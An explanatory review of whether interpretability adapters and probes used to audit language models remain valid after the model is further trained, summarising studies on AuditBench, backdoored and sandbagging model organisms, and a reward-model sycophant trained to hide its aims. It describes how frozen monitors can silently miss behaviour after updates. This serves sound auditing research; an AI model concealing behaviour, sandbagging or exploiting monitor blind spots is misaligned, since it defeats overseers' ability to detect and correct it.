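# Whether inspection adapters stay valid after the underlying model is further trained

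## What an inspection adapter is and what it means for it to stay valid

An inspection adapter is a small trained add-on that makes a language model's learned behaviours or internal states readable to an auditor. The auditor attaches it to the model, or feeds it numbers copied from inside the model, and gets back a description in ordinary sentences, for example that the model plays down fire risks or that it thinks the current conversation is a test. These descriptions are useful because a model's normal answers often leave out what it learned in training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, write that pre-release audits commonly use one family of these tools.

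An auditor trains the adapter on one checkpoint, a version of the model's weights saved during training, which is called the source checkpoint. The developer then continues training and some weeks later hands over a different model, often under the same name. Any model the developer makes from the source checkpoint by further training or merging is a successor, and someone has to decide whether the old adapter can still read it. A reader is any trained instrument of this kind, including some much simpler than an adapter.

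Auditors may want to reuse an adapter because training a new one can be expensive. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 682 models with known behaviours to train their adapters, and an auditor repeating the procedure on a successor would have to build such a collection again. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) point out that an auditor is more likely to receive a fine-tuned copy of a model than the original, and that training a new reader for each copy would cost more than the audit. Not every design is so expensive to train. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) needed 10 hours on one high-end chip for a model with 8 billion weights, and 90 hours for one with 70 billion.

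Developers also audit models while the models are still changing. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* discusses a system card (the safety report released with a model) in which a developer describes running the same evaluations on many snapshots of one model and using the results to steer its training. In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports findings from several versions of the model and says that the effects of individual internal features often changed over the later stages of training. A third-party summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, describes the text-writing reader in that audit as an earlier version of the same model, trained for the purpose. If the summary is right, the reader was describing a different version of the model from the one it was trained from.

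### Weights, activations and further training

A language model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes from a particular text. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector for each, called the residual stream. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its own result to it, so "the activation at layer 24" means the vector after 24 layers have added their results. Since activations depend on the weights as well as on the text, the same sentence gives different activations in a successor. If the activations still encode the same information but in a different way, the change is called representational drift.

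Many successors, and nearly all inspection adapters, are made with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For example, a weight matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and trains two thin matrices, *B* with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and *A* with 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so that the layer computes with *W* + *BA*. Together, *B* and *A* hold about 131,000 numbers, under 1% of the number in *W*. The user can keep them in a separate file and attach or remove them, or add *BA* to *W* permanently.

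Developers change a model after its first training in several ways, and each produces successors.

- Supervised fine-tuning shows the model prompts with model answers and adjusts the weights so that those answers become more probable.
- Preference training uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and makes the better one more probable relative to the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the common form.
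- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjusts the language model so that its own answers earn higher scores. In a newer variant an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, replaces the reward model.
- Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. The result keeps the first model's architecture and takes over habits from the second.
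- Merging involves no training text. It combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them. Two weight changes applied together can do something other than the sum of their separate effects, which is called parameter interference.

One public model can go through several rounds of further training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) studied the four released checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2-7B: the base model, then the versions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with automatic checks. To stay valid throughout, an inspection adapter trained on the base model would have to work on three later versions, even before any outside user fine-tunes the model.

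### Where the two kinds of adapter sit

A self-report adapter is a LoRA adapter on the audited model that makes the model describe what it has learned. The introspection adapters of Shenoy and colleagues are the main example. Training starts from many fine-tuned copies of the source checkpoint. Each copy is a model organism, a model deliberately given a known behaviour so that auditing methods can be tested on it. If Δᵢ is the weight change that gave copy *i* its behaviour, the copy with the adapter attached has weights *W* + Δᵢ + *BA*. The researchers ask each copy about its behaviour and adjust only *B* and *A*, which all the copies share, to make the correct description more probable. At audit time, the unknown change Δ in the successor replaces Δᵢ, and the auditor asks the same sort of question.

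This adapter therefore runs inside the changed model. It receives activations computed by changed weights, and its output passes through more changed weights before the model produces a sentence. Further training can disrupt the adapter by changing either the activations it receives or how later layers process its output.

An activation reader is a separate model from the one being audited. The auditor runs the audited model on some text, copies one or more residual-stream vectors from a chosen layer, and inserts them at a marked place in the reader's prompt. Some readers, such as the activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues, then answer a question about the vectors. Others, such as the natural language autoencoders introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), describe them freely.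 A reader usually starts as a copy of the source checkpoint and stays on those weights, with its own training added. When the developer updates the audited model, the vectors the reader receives change, but the reader does not.

A self-report adapter describes the model's standing tendencies, so the auditor doesn't need an example of the bad behaviour. An activation reader describes the model's state at one point in one text, so the auditor has to choose a text and a position where what they are looking for is present.

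### The linear probe as the simplest reader

A linear probe predicts a single property from an activation, for instance whether a prompt is harmful. It multiplies each entry of the activation vector *h* by a fixed coefficient, adds up the products and adds a constant:

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

The researcher fits *w* and *b* on labelled examples. To turn the score *s* into an alarm, the user picks a threshold *T* and flags every prompt whose score reaches it.

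Most studies of how readers perform after the model they were trained on is updated concern probes, because probes take very little compute to train and run. This allowed Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, to evaluate 2,520 combinations of model, property, update, layer and random seed. The results are relevant to activation readers because they take the same vectors as input as probes do, so a change large enough to mislead a probe also changes the activation reader's input.

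Evidence from probes is still indirect. A probe has a single direction *w* and cannot adjust when a vector moves. An activation reader has billions of weights and was trained on very varied vectors, so it may still work after a movement that ruins a probe. It may also fail in a way that a probe cannot, by writing a fluent description of something that is not in the vector. The inference is weaker still for self-report adapters, which, unlike probes, have to work from inside the changed model.

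### Four tests of validity

"Still valid" can mean at least four things, and a reader may meet one standard while missing another.

The ranking test checks whether the reader still scores the cases it should catch above those it should not. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing. Duan counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop, and treated a probe whose AUC ended below 0.70 as no longer usable. The ranking test is the relevant one for an auditor who sorts thousands of transcripts by score and reads the top fifty.

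An automatic alarm must also pass a threshold test. Its user sets *T* so that the reader flags a small share of harmless cases, often 1%, and then keeps *T* fixed. The alarm passes if that share, the false-positive rate, stays near its target on the successor. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, say that an alarm "fails closed" if the rate at least doubles, since it now blocks prompts it used to allow, and "fails open" if the rate falls to half or less.

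The AUC uses no threshold, so it can miss such failures completely. In an invented example, ten harmless prompts score 1 through 10, five harmful ones score 9.5, 12, 13, 14 and 15, and the user sets *T* at 10. One harmless prompt in ten sets off the alarm, as intended, and so do four of the five harmful ones. Of the 50 pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, 49 are in the right order, which gives an AUC of 0.98. Now suppose an update raises or lowers every score by 3.

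| Model | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source checkpoint | 1 of 10 | 4 of 5 | 0.98 |
| Successor, all scores up by 3 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 0.98 |
| Successor, all scores down by 3 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 0.98 |

The order of the prompts never changes, so the AUC stays the same. But the false-positive rate rises from 10% to 40% in one successor, and in the other the alarm fires less often and misses one more harmful prompt than before. Further training can cause a uniform shift like this simply by adding the same vector *d* to every activation. Each score then becomes *w* · (*h* + *d*) + *b*, which is the old score plus the constant *w* · *d*.

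Neither measure suits an adapter that writes sentences. Judging one takes two numbers, one for how often it reports what is true and one for how often it reports something false. Shenoy and colleagues mostly give the share of answers that correctly describe the implanted behaviour, which they note captures only true positives. An adapter that listed the same twenty common faults for every model would score well on this measure whenever the real fault was on the list. One paragraph can also mix true and false statements, so *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) assesses each claim in an explanation separately.

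It is also hard to establish whether a reader's report is true. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain, an auditor can check a reader's claims about the input text against the text itself, but has nothing to compare with a claim about a belief the model never expressed. Researchers can avoid this problem for behaviours by using model organisms, since they put the behaviour there themselves. Readers also make mistakes on the source checkpoint. Karvonen and colleagues observe that theirs often answers even when its confidence is low. The number of wrong reports on a successor is therefore hard to interpret without a count from the source checkpoint on the same questions.

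The last standard is comparison with a fresh reader, trained in the same way on the successor. Without it, a drop in accuracy could mean either that the old reader is out of date or that the new model is harder to read. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiment, prompts listed several entity-task pairs, and a probe had to recover from the activations which task belonged to the entity in question. During reinforcement learning on code, the accuracy of a probe trained on the base model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Probes fitted anew at each checkpoint also got worse, ending at 0.792. A new probe would therefore have avoided 0.078 of the 0.150 loss, while the remaining 0.072 affects new and old probes alike.

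A reader is stale if it has lost accuracy on a successor where a freshly trained reader would still work. Comparing the two takes little work for probes. For a self-report adapter, it requires remaking the whole set of model organisms from the successor, which is the work that reusing the adapter was supposed to avoid.

### Three causes of a wrong reading

An inspection adapter may fail on a further-trained model because the training removed a distinction that the original model made. If the activations no longer separate the two kinds of case, no adapter can recover the distinction, so retraining the adapter will not help.

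The information may instead have moved. Suppose that an update rotates every activation, turning *h* into *Rh*, where *R* is a rotation. The old probe then computes *w* · *Rh*, which can be far from *w* · *h*. Unlike the uniform shift above, this can change the ranking as well as the alarm rate. But the information is still there, and a probe with the coefficients *Rw* would give exactly the old scores, because (*Rw*) · (*Rh*) = *w* · *h*. Duan's results on two small open models look much more like movement than erasure: in 42 combinations where he retrained the probe, the new one recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. When the information has moved, an alternative to retraining is realignment, which fits a map from the successor's activations back to those of the source checkpoint and leaves the old probe unchanged.

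Moved information is dangerous mainly because there is no sign that it has moved. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which concerns models trained to lower a probe's score, warns that a frozen probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour persists. A developer relying on that score would wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

The remaining possibility is that the successor has a behaviour the reader never learned to name. The behaviour may be plainly present in activations that have barely moved, but the reader's training included nothing like it. The reader may then report a different behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues found that their adapters, when applied to models without the behaviours seen in training, tended to report behaviours from the training set anyway. A reader can also miss things before any update. Bazzani and Mossing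 suggest that, even on the model it was trained for, a reader may omit a useful fact because the activations do not contain it, because the reader's training did not reward mentioning it, or because the reader has not yet learned to report it. Further training of the audited model adds facts that the reader could miss for either of the last two reasons.

Training a fresh reader helps to tell the causes apart, though only partly. If it succeeds where the old one fails, the information had moved. If it fails too, the information may be gone, or the fresh reader may have the same gap as the old one because it was trained on the same examples. An auditor who suspects a particular behaviour can then fit a probe for that one property on labelled cases from the successor. If the probe succeeds, the information is there and the reader needs new kinds of training example. If the probe fails, the information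 may still be there, since a linear probe finds only what the model encodes linearly and what a limited set of labels is enough to pick out. Several causes can also act at once, and Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the gap between their frozen and refitted probes does not show how much of the change is rotation and how much is lost information.

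## Theory: how changed weights reach an unchanged adapter

A LoRA adapter adds its correction to the output of an existing layer, so a single layer is enough to show where further training interferes with it. Call the vector that enters the layer *x*, and the layer's weight matrix in the source checkpoint *W*₀. With the adapter attached, the layer computes

*W*₀*x* + *BAx*

Further training turns the matrix into *W*₀ + *D*. It changes earlier layers too, so the same text now delivers a different vector, *x*′ = *x* + *d*. The adapter's matrices are the same as before, and the layer computes

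(*W*₀ + *D*)*x*′ + *BAx*′

Multiplying this out gives the old output plus four new terms: *W*₀*d*, *Dx*, *Dd* and *BAd*. The first three involve neither *A* nor *B*, so they are changes in the model's own output. Only *BAd* is a change in the adapter's contribution.

*BAd* is zero whenever *d* is at right angles to every row of *A*. For example, if a layer is three numbers wide and a rank-1 adapter has *A* = (1, 0, 0), then *x* = (2, 1, 4) gives *Ax* = 2. A drift of (0, 3, 0) leaves *Ax*′ at 2, so the adapter's contribution doesn't change. A drift of (1, 0, 0), which is a third as large, raises *Ax*′ to 3 and increases the adapter's contribution by half.

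This algebra is exact for one linear layer. A whole model has nonlinear steps between its layers, and the *d* that reaches a late layer includes any differences in the outputs of earlier adapted layers. These differences can grow or cancel as they pass through the model, and the formula doesn't determine which will happen.

A self-report adapter also relies on drift for its information about the fine-tuning. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* that in the standard design the adapter and the fine-tuning update run side by side in each layer. The adapter receives the layer's input but not the output of the update next to it, so any information it gets about the fine-tuning must come from earlier layers, through *d*. If *BAd* were zero in every layer, the adapter would add the same vectors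 to every successor, and any difference between two successors' reports would have to come from the rest of the model. Training on many model organisms exposes the adapter to many different drifts, so whether a successor's drift resembles those seen in training should matter more than whether it is small.

An activation reader's own weights stay fixed, so *D* is zero throughout the reader. Drift enters only once, when the auditor inserts *h* + *d* instead of *h*.

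### How much of the drift an adapter catches

A rank-16 adapter responds to its input along only 16 directions. In a layer of width 5,120, those directions capture on average 16/5,120, or 0.3%, of the squared length of a random *d*, which corresponds to about 5.6% of its length. This calculation assumes that *d* is equally likely to point in any direction and that the 16 rows of *A* are independent. It ignores that *A* amplifies some of its directions more than others.

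The effect on the output depends on the size of the caught drift relative to the part of *x* that the adapter was using. Suppose that *d* is a fifth as long as *x*, and that 5% of the squared length of *x* lies in the 16 directions because training favours directions that carry something useful. Random drift then changes the adapter's input by about 5%. The change is 20% if the drift has the same 5% share in those directions as *x* does, and 89% if it lies entirely within them. The low figure of 0.3% therefore assumes random drift, but several measurements suggest that the drift is not random.

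Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model with LoRA on different texts and compared the average movement of harmless prompts' activations with the direction *w* of a frozen harmfulness probe. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of about 0.012 with *w*. Training on the general instruction dataset Alpaca gave cosines of 0.003 or less. Training on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF gave 0.035 to 0.046, which is still nearly a right angle but puts five to nine times as much squared length along *w* as random drift would. Safety training also moved the activations farther overall. Their movement along *w* (length times cosine) was 0.8 to 2.1 units after safety training and at most 0.05 after general training. Each dataset and duration had only one training run, so the sizes are rough, but they suggest that training on a subject moves activations along the directions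 used to read that subject.

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can add much the same vector to a model's activations whatever the text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms and averaged the difference between fine-tuned and original activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. When decoded into words, the average difference pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning. Adding it to the activations while the model wrote produced text resembling the fine-tuning data. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning set mostly removed the effect. Researchers train self-report adapters on model organisms, so an adapter might come to rely on a constant trace that a successor model with broader training doesn't have.

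Cosine similarity between old and new activations is a poor guide to how much an adapter will be affected, because it can stay high even when the activations have changed substantially. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0.96, the difference between them is still 28% as long as either one. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the small model Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, and the average cosine stayed at 0.96 or above in all three layers he examined. He also passed the activations through a frozen sparse autoencoder, which converts each activation into a long list of feature values, most of them zero. The cosine between the old and new lists fell as low as 0.557. After he subtracted the average change in activations, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the remaining variance at layer 7, but only 17% to 33% at layer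 22. How much the change affects an adapter in an early layer may therefore depend largely on how much weight *A* gives to one direction.

### When later layers use the adapter's output differently

Even if the adapter contributes the same vector as before, the rest of the model may process it differently. Let *u* = *BAx*′ be the adapter's contribution, and let *V* be the next weight matrix to receive it. In the source checkpoint, *V* maps *u* to *Vu*. Further training changes *V* to *V* + *E*, so the result becomes *Vu* + *Eu*. The extra term *Eu* is a cross-term between the update and the adapter, and cross-terms of this kind also cause problems in merged models. Its size does not depend on *d*. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) makes the general point that what a network computes depends jointly on the activations and the weights that next receive them.

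Yoshida and colleagues traced which parts of a model determine a self-report. They took ten pairs of fine-tuned models, each with one model that had become safer in some category and one that had become riskier, and had each model continue the words "I became slightly". They then copied activations from one model of a pair into the other and measured how much this shifted the choice between "safer" and "riskier". The largest effects came from what the original weights *W*₀ computed in late feed-forward layers, rather than from what the adapter and the fine-tuning update added there. In these models, the adapter's report therefore depends heavily on late weights that the adapter does not contain. If a developer's next round of training changes those weights, it also changes how the model turns the evidence into a word.

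An activation reader avoids this problem, since its own later layers never change. But both kinds of adapter share a more basic problem: a model can behave exactly as before while an old reader can no longer read it. Suppose a developer multiplied every final-layer activation by an invertible matrix *M* and multiplied the output matrix by its inverse. The model's answers would stay the same, but a frozen probe's scores on that layer could be far off, as after a rotation. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove the converse. If two models always give the same output scores, an invertible linear map connects their final-layer activations, plus a constant shift where the output layer has adjustable offsets. The proof requires activations that span the whole space and output matrices of full rank, and it covers only the last layer, while auditors often read middle ones.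 Fine-tuning starts from the source checkpoint's weights and probably puts little pressure on them to change so thoroughly. Still, passing the same behavioural tests is no evidence that a successor's activations suit an old reader.

### Rotation, shift and stretching

The effect of drift on a linear probe can be worked out almost completely. The probe's score *w* · *x* + *b* depends on *x* only along the direction of *w*, so movement at right angles to *w* leaves the score unchanged, as Tsatsos (2026) notes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Each row of *A* takes one such linear reading of its input, so the same geometry applies to the 16 numbers that an adapter extracts in a layer. It does not cover what the adapter then does with those numbers, so the figures below are only a guide for a complete adapter.

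Assume that harmless and harmful prompts each have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and let *g* be the distance between the two averages divided by that spread. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one then has mean *g* and standard deviation √2, measured in units of the spread. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

AUC = Φ(*g*/√2)

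Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With *g* = 3, the AUC is 0.983.

**Rotation.** Suppose that further training turns the line between the two averages by an angle θ away from the probe's direction, while the clouds of activations stay equally wide in every direction. The probe then keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation. At 30 degrees, within the range of 17 to 35 that Tsatsos measured, that fraction is 0.87, so a separation of 3 falls to 2.6 and the AUC falls from 0.983 to 0.967. By this formula, Duan would count a big drop at about 45 degrees and call the probe unusable at about 76. A weaker probe, with an initial separation of *g* = 1.5, loses about twice as much AUC at 30 degrees, falling from 0.856 to 0.821.

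The assumption that activations form round clouds is the doubtful one, because real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. If part of the rotation is at right angles to *w*, the probe can keep more than cos θ, a pattern Tsatsos found in distilled models. The probe keeps less if training makes prompts vary more along *w*.

**Shift.** A uniform shift changes the false-positive rate but not the AUC, as in the invented example earlier. With normally distributed scores, the size of the change can be calculated. For harmless scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a threshold *T* flags a share

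1 − Φ((*T* − μ)/σ)

A 1% target puts *T* 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean. If harmless scores rise by one standard deviation, *T* is 1.33 standard deviations above the new mean, and the alarm rate becomes about 9%. If their spread also grows by a fifth, *T* is 1.33/1.2, or 1.11, new standard deviations above the mean, and the rate is about 13%. These figures assume that the upper tail is normal, and real scores are most likely to depart from normality there. Shire and Kim use the same tail formula to estimate alarm rates after an update, and found that estimates from the changes in mean and spread were within a factor of 1.5 of the new rate in 57 of 63 cases.

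**Stretching.** The effect of a change in spread depends on whether the gap between the classes changes with it. If every distance along the score axis grows by a fifth, the prompts stay in the same order and only the threshold is wrong. If the spread grows while the gap stays fixed, the classes overlap more and the ranking gets worse too. The table applies each change to the probe with *g* = 3 and a threshold set for 1% false positives.

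| Change after further training | AUC | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1% | 75% |
| Gap turns by 30°, harmless scores stay in place | 0.967 | 1% | 61% |
| All scores rise by one standard deviation | 0.983 | 9% | 95% |
| All scores fall by one standard deviation | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% |
| Gap and spread both grow by a fifth | 0.983 | 2.6% | 86% |
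| All scores rise by one standard deviation and the spread grows by a fifth | 0.961 | 13% | 92% |

The rotation lowers AUC by only 0.016, but at the fixed threshold the probe misses 39% of harmful prompts instead of 25%. The downward shift halves the share of harmful prompts that the probe detects.

Shift and loss of separation also need different repairs. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) demonstrates this using artificial scores with a known fault. A pure shift left the AUC unchanged but lowered accuracy at the old threshold from 0.735 to 0.550, and choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift. Weakening the signal relative to the noise lowered the AUC by up to 0.13, and a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37% of the lost accuracy. Varshney recommends scoring the same prompts on both versions of a model and fitting a line from the old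 scores to the new ones, which distinguishes the two faults.

### Reasons to expect stability, and reasons to expect failure

Fine-tuning seems to leave many of a model's existing mechanisms in place. Tsatsos reviews studies in which it made small additions to abilities the model already had, or strengthened components that were already performing the task. That would keep *d* small and leave later layers treating the adapter's output much as before. He also cites an exception, in which some forms of post-training give a model a distinct mechanism for refusing requests. This matters for audits because safety training may change the parts of the model that a safety reader is meant to inspect.

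A second argument for stability is that many updates have low rank and are small compared with the original weights. Khan, Li and colleagues (2024) make this argument for task adapters in *PortLLM*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on further text with a rank-64 LoRA, then attached rank-8 task adapters trained on the original model. On yes-or-no questions, the old adapter scored 90.2%, compared with 90.7% for one trained on the updated model. On school mathematics problems, the old adapter scored 41.3%, compared with 35.0% for the new one and 15.2% for the updated model with no adapter.

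Khan and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than their results. They show that the difference between the old adapter and the fresh one is on average 136 times smaller than the model's full weights by one measure, and conclude that it is negligible. But the adapter itself would also be negligible by that standard, and it raised the mathematics score by 26 points. It would be more useful to compare the difference with the adapter.

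Duan's results are also evidence that low rank doesn't make an update safe for frozen probes. Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits, changes weights throughout a model, yet it lowered the probes' AUC by a median of 0.002 to 0.006. Rank-16 LoRA updates change far fewer independent directions in each matrix, but they lowered AUC by 0.037, with big drops in 43% of cases. Duan suggests this is because quantisation is meant to preserve what the model computes and fine-tuning is not.

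Longer training by a developer can do more damage. In *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues trained a mathematics adapter on Qwen2-7B and moved it unchanged to Qwen2.5-7B, a version with continued pretraining. Its score on the same kind of school problems fell from 81.0% to 40.0%, while a fresh adapter reached 84.9%. But when a programming adapter was moved between the same two models, its score on one test rose from 62.8% to 75.6%, level with a fresh one. *ReLoRA* (2026) reports that old adapters did worse on updated models than on the original, but still better than no adapter.

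To find the reason, Gu and colleagues compared activations in the two Qwen models. Activations in the attention layers, which move information between tokens, had similar patterns in both models. Those in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to hold much of a model's knowledge, did not. They also derived an upper bound on how much the loss of an adapter trained with their own method, which randomly masks feed-forward outputs, can change when the underlying model changes. One term in the bound is *L*ρ, where ρ limits the size of the change in the feed-forward weights and *L* is how sharply the loss can respond to it, so the bound loosens as training goes on. When the bound is loose, the adapter could fail but won't necessarily do so. The derivation also assumes that the loss splits into separate attention and feed-forward parts, which is hard to reconcile with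 a transformer layer, where the feed-forward part takes the attention part's output as its input.

All of this evidence on moving adapters concerns task adapters, which are meant to improve answers, and an updated model may already be better at the task without one. A self-report adapter can't benefit in this way, because it has to convey what further training did, including things that no model organism in its training had done. Suppose further training gives the model a new habit and encodes it along directions that previously carried nothing. The adapter's training would have done little to align the rows of *A* with those directions, so *BAd* stays close to zero and the adapter's old readings remain accurate. But that layer of the adapter also picks up almost nothing about the new habit, which can appear in the report only if another layer turns it into something the adapter does detect.

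## Controlled tests of self-report adapters on models given known behaviours

The algebra doesn't show how often an adapter detects a behaviour that its training never included, so researchers have tested adapters on model organisms, which are models given known behaviours. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) started this line of work with Diff Interpretation Tuning, in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. For each of 4,760 topics, they trained a rank-1 LoRA that made a model bring up the topic only when the user's message began with a secret code. They then trained one rank-16 adapter on 4,660 of these models to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?", and tested it on the other 100.

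A second language model graded each answer from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. On Qwen3-4B, answers to the same question averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. Asking twenty ordinary questions with the secret code in front of them scored 4.73, so the adapter did about as well as an auditor who already knew the code.

The adapter still worked when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger, scoring 4.58 to 4.66, but it failed on a different kind of behaviour. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to state the headline behind a set of news stories that a model had learned, and it scored 4.22 on that task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models. Both sets of models came from the same source checkpoint, so narrow training is a more likely reason than drift. Goel and colleagues also blame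 the limited variety of their examples. An adapter trained to name the secret code instead of the topic was correct in 0 of 100 cases on each of five base models. An auditor may therefore learn what a model does without learning what triggers it.

### Training one adapter on hundreds of varied models

Shenoy and colleagues kept the basic design but used larger models and much more varied behaviours. Most of their experiments start from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model. They used LoRA fine-tuning to make the model organisms, which fall into eight categories.

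| Category | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Backdoors (behaviours with a trigger) | 100 | Introduces errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Rules of thumb | 98 | Always picks the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Benign roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |
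| Harmful behaviour among distractions | 56 | Builds unhealthy dependence, alongside harmless quirks |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 28 | Answers mathematics correctly only when given a password |

The main adapter used six of these categories, without the last two. The first stage trains the shared adapter as described earlier. With *x* for a question put to copy *i* and *y* for the correct first-person answer, the researchers minimise the average of

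−log *p*(*y* | *x*; *W* + Δᵢ + *BA*)

over copies, questions and answers. Most of the questions are general and the correct answer differs from copy to copy. The adapter can therefore do well only if its output depends on something that Δᵢ changed. To keep it from relying on accidental clues, Shenoy and colleagues mixed ordinary chat into several categories, added false triggers that led to normal answers, and removed sentences in which a model stated its own rule.

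A second stage uses preference training against false reports. The researchers keep back a tenth of the copies, let the adapter describe them, and have a language model score each description from 1 to 10. They then form pairs in which the better description scores at least 7 and beats the other by at least 2. The true description also enters as a 10, and descriptions of unrelated behaviours enter as 1s. For a pair with better answer *y*⁺ and worse answer *y*⁻, the DPO loss is

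−log σ(β[*r*(*y*⁺) − *r*(*y*⁻)])

Here *r*(*y*) is the logarithm of how much more probable *y* has become since the end of the first stage, σ is the logistic function, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the true description becomes more probable relative to the false one. Many of the false descriptions are the adapter's own earlier mistakes, so this stage directly trains it to avoid them. This stage raised the share of correct reports in every group of models tested, with the largest gains on AuditBench and the models with distractions.

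### Results on models from other projects

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to compare auditing tools. They chose 14 behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. For each behaviour, they trained two models on chats that showed it and two on documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit its behaviour.

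An AI agent questions one of these models, with or without an extra auditing tool, then makes ten guesses about the implanted behaviour. The audit succeeds if any guess is correct. Shenoy and colleagues ran the agent 16 times per model and report success rates of 59% with their adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with an activation oracle, the best of the tools that examine the model's internals.

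The lead over other tools may be smaller than this. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for a tool in which a second language model writes many opening passages and the audited model continues them. Each figure comes from 896 runs. The standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points if all runs were independent, and it is larger because repeated runs on one model are not. A one-point difference is therefore no evidence that the adapter is better. The adapter does seem to add a lot to plain conversation, with which the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The more recent *LoRAcles* also reports the best results on AuditBench. It trains a language model to read a LoRA's weights and answer questions about them.

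Shenoy and colleagues also questioned the AuditBench models directly, without the agent. The adapter produced at least one correct report for 50 of the 56 models. This is an easier standard, because an auditor who doesn't know the answer still has to pick the correct report out of the others.

Shenoy and colleagues next tested the adapter on nine models trained to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher, which someone could have made through a company's fine-tuning service. A language model condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses per run. One of the five was right in 57.8% of runs, and at least once for seven of the nine models. The reports described the missing refusals but never the cipher. In one run that counted as a success, the correct guess came second, behind a guess that the model played down medical emergencies, which the researchers call a common false report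 of the adapter.

The reward-model sycophant is a harder case because it has many behaviours. Anthropic trained it to exploit 52 supposed biases of a reward model and to hide that it was doing so, then rebuilt it on Llama 3.3 70B for other researchers to use. With the adapter, the model's answers to 100 questions revealed 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without it. One of the 16 was a bias the model had generalised to without direct training. But no answer mentioned their shared purpose, which was to score well with the reward model. For every organism in the adapter's training, the correct answer described a single behaviour, so the training never rewarded naming a common cause.

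The last two targets came from an exercise at the UK government's AI Security Institute, where one team trained models to hide their abilities and ten detection methods failed to identify them reliably. Shenoy and colleagues used an adapter whose training included examples of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Its answers never described the hidden underperformance accurately and mostly copied the form of its training examples, such as a claim to fail at current events unless given a password. The researchers therefore counted any claim of sandbagging, accurate or not. Such claims made up 33.0% of answers on the two models and 15.8% on AuditBench models, which don't sandbag.

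That difference is suggestive, but it comes from two models. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless Llama 70B model as a control, and they warn that the adapter may be responding to another feature the two models share with its sandbagging examples. An auditor who found a rate of 33% in a single model would also need to know how widely the rate varies among models with no hidden behaviour.

### Behaviours already present when the adapter was trained

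All of these targets acquired their behaviours in training after the source checkpoint. Shenoy and colleagues also tested source checkpoints that already had the behaviour. They further fine-tuned copies of an AuditBench model to have harmful roles and backdoors, trained an adapter on those copies, and attached it to the original AuditBench model. They did this for two behaviours: giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise, and passing off hard-coded test answers as complete solutions.

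The adapter reported these older behaviours in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the same behaviours were added after adapter training. The training procedure accounts for much of the difference. Every copy had the older behaviour, but the correct answer never mentioned it, so the adapter learned to report how each copy differed and leave out what they shared.

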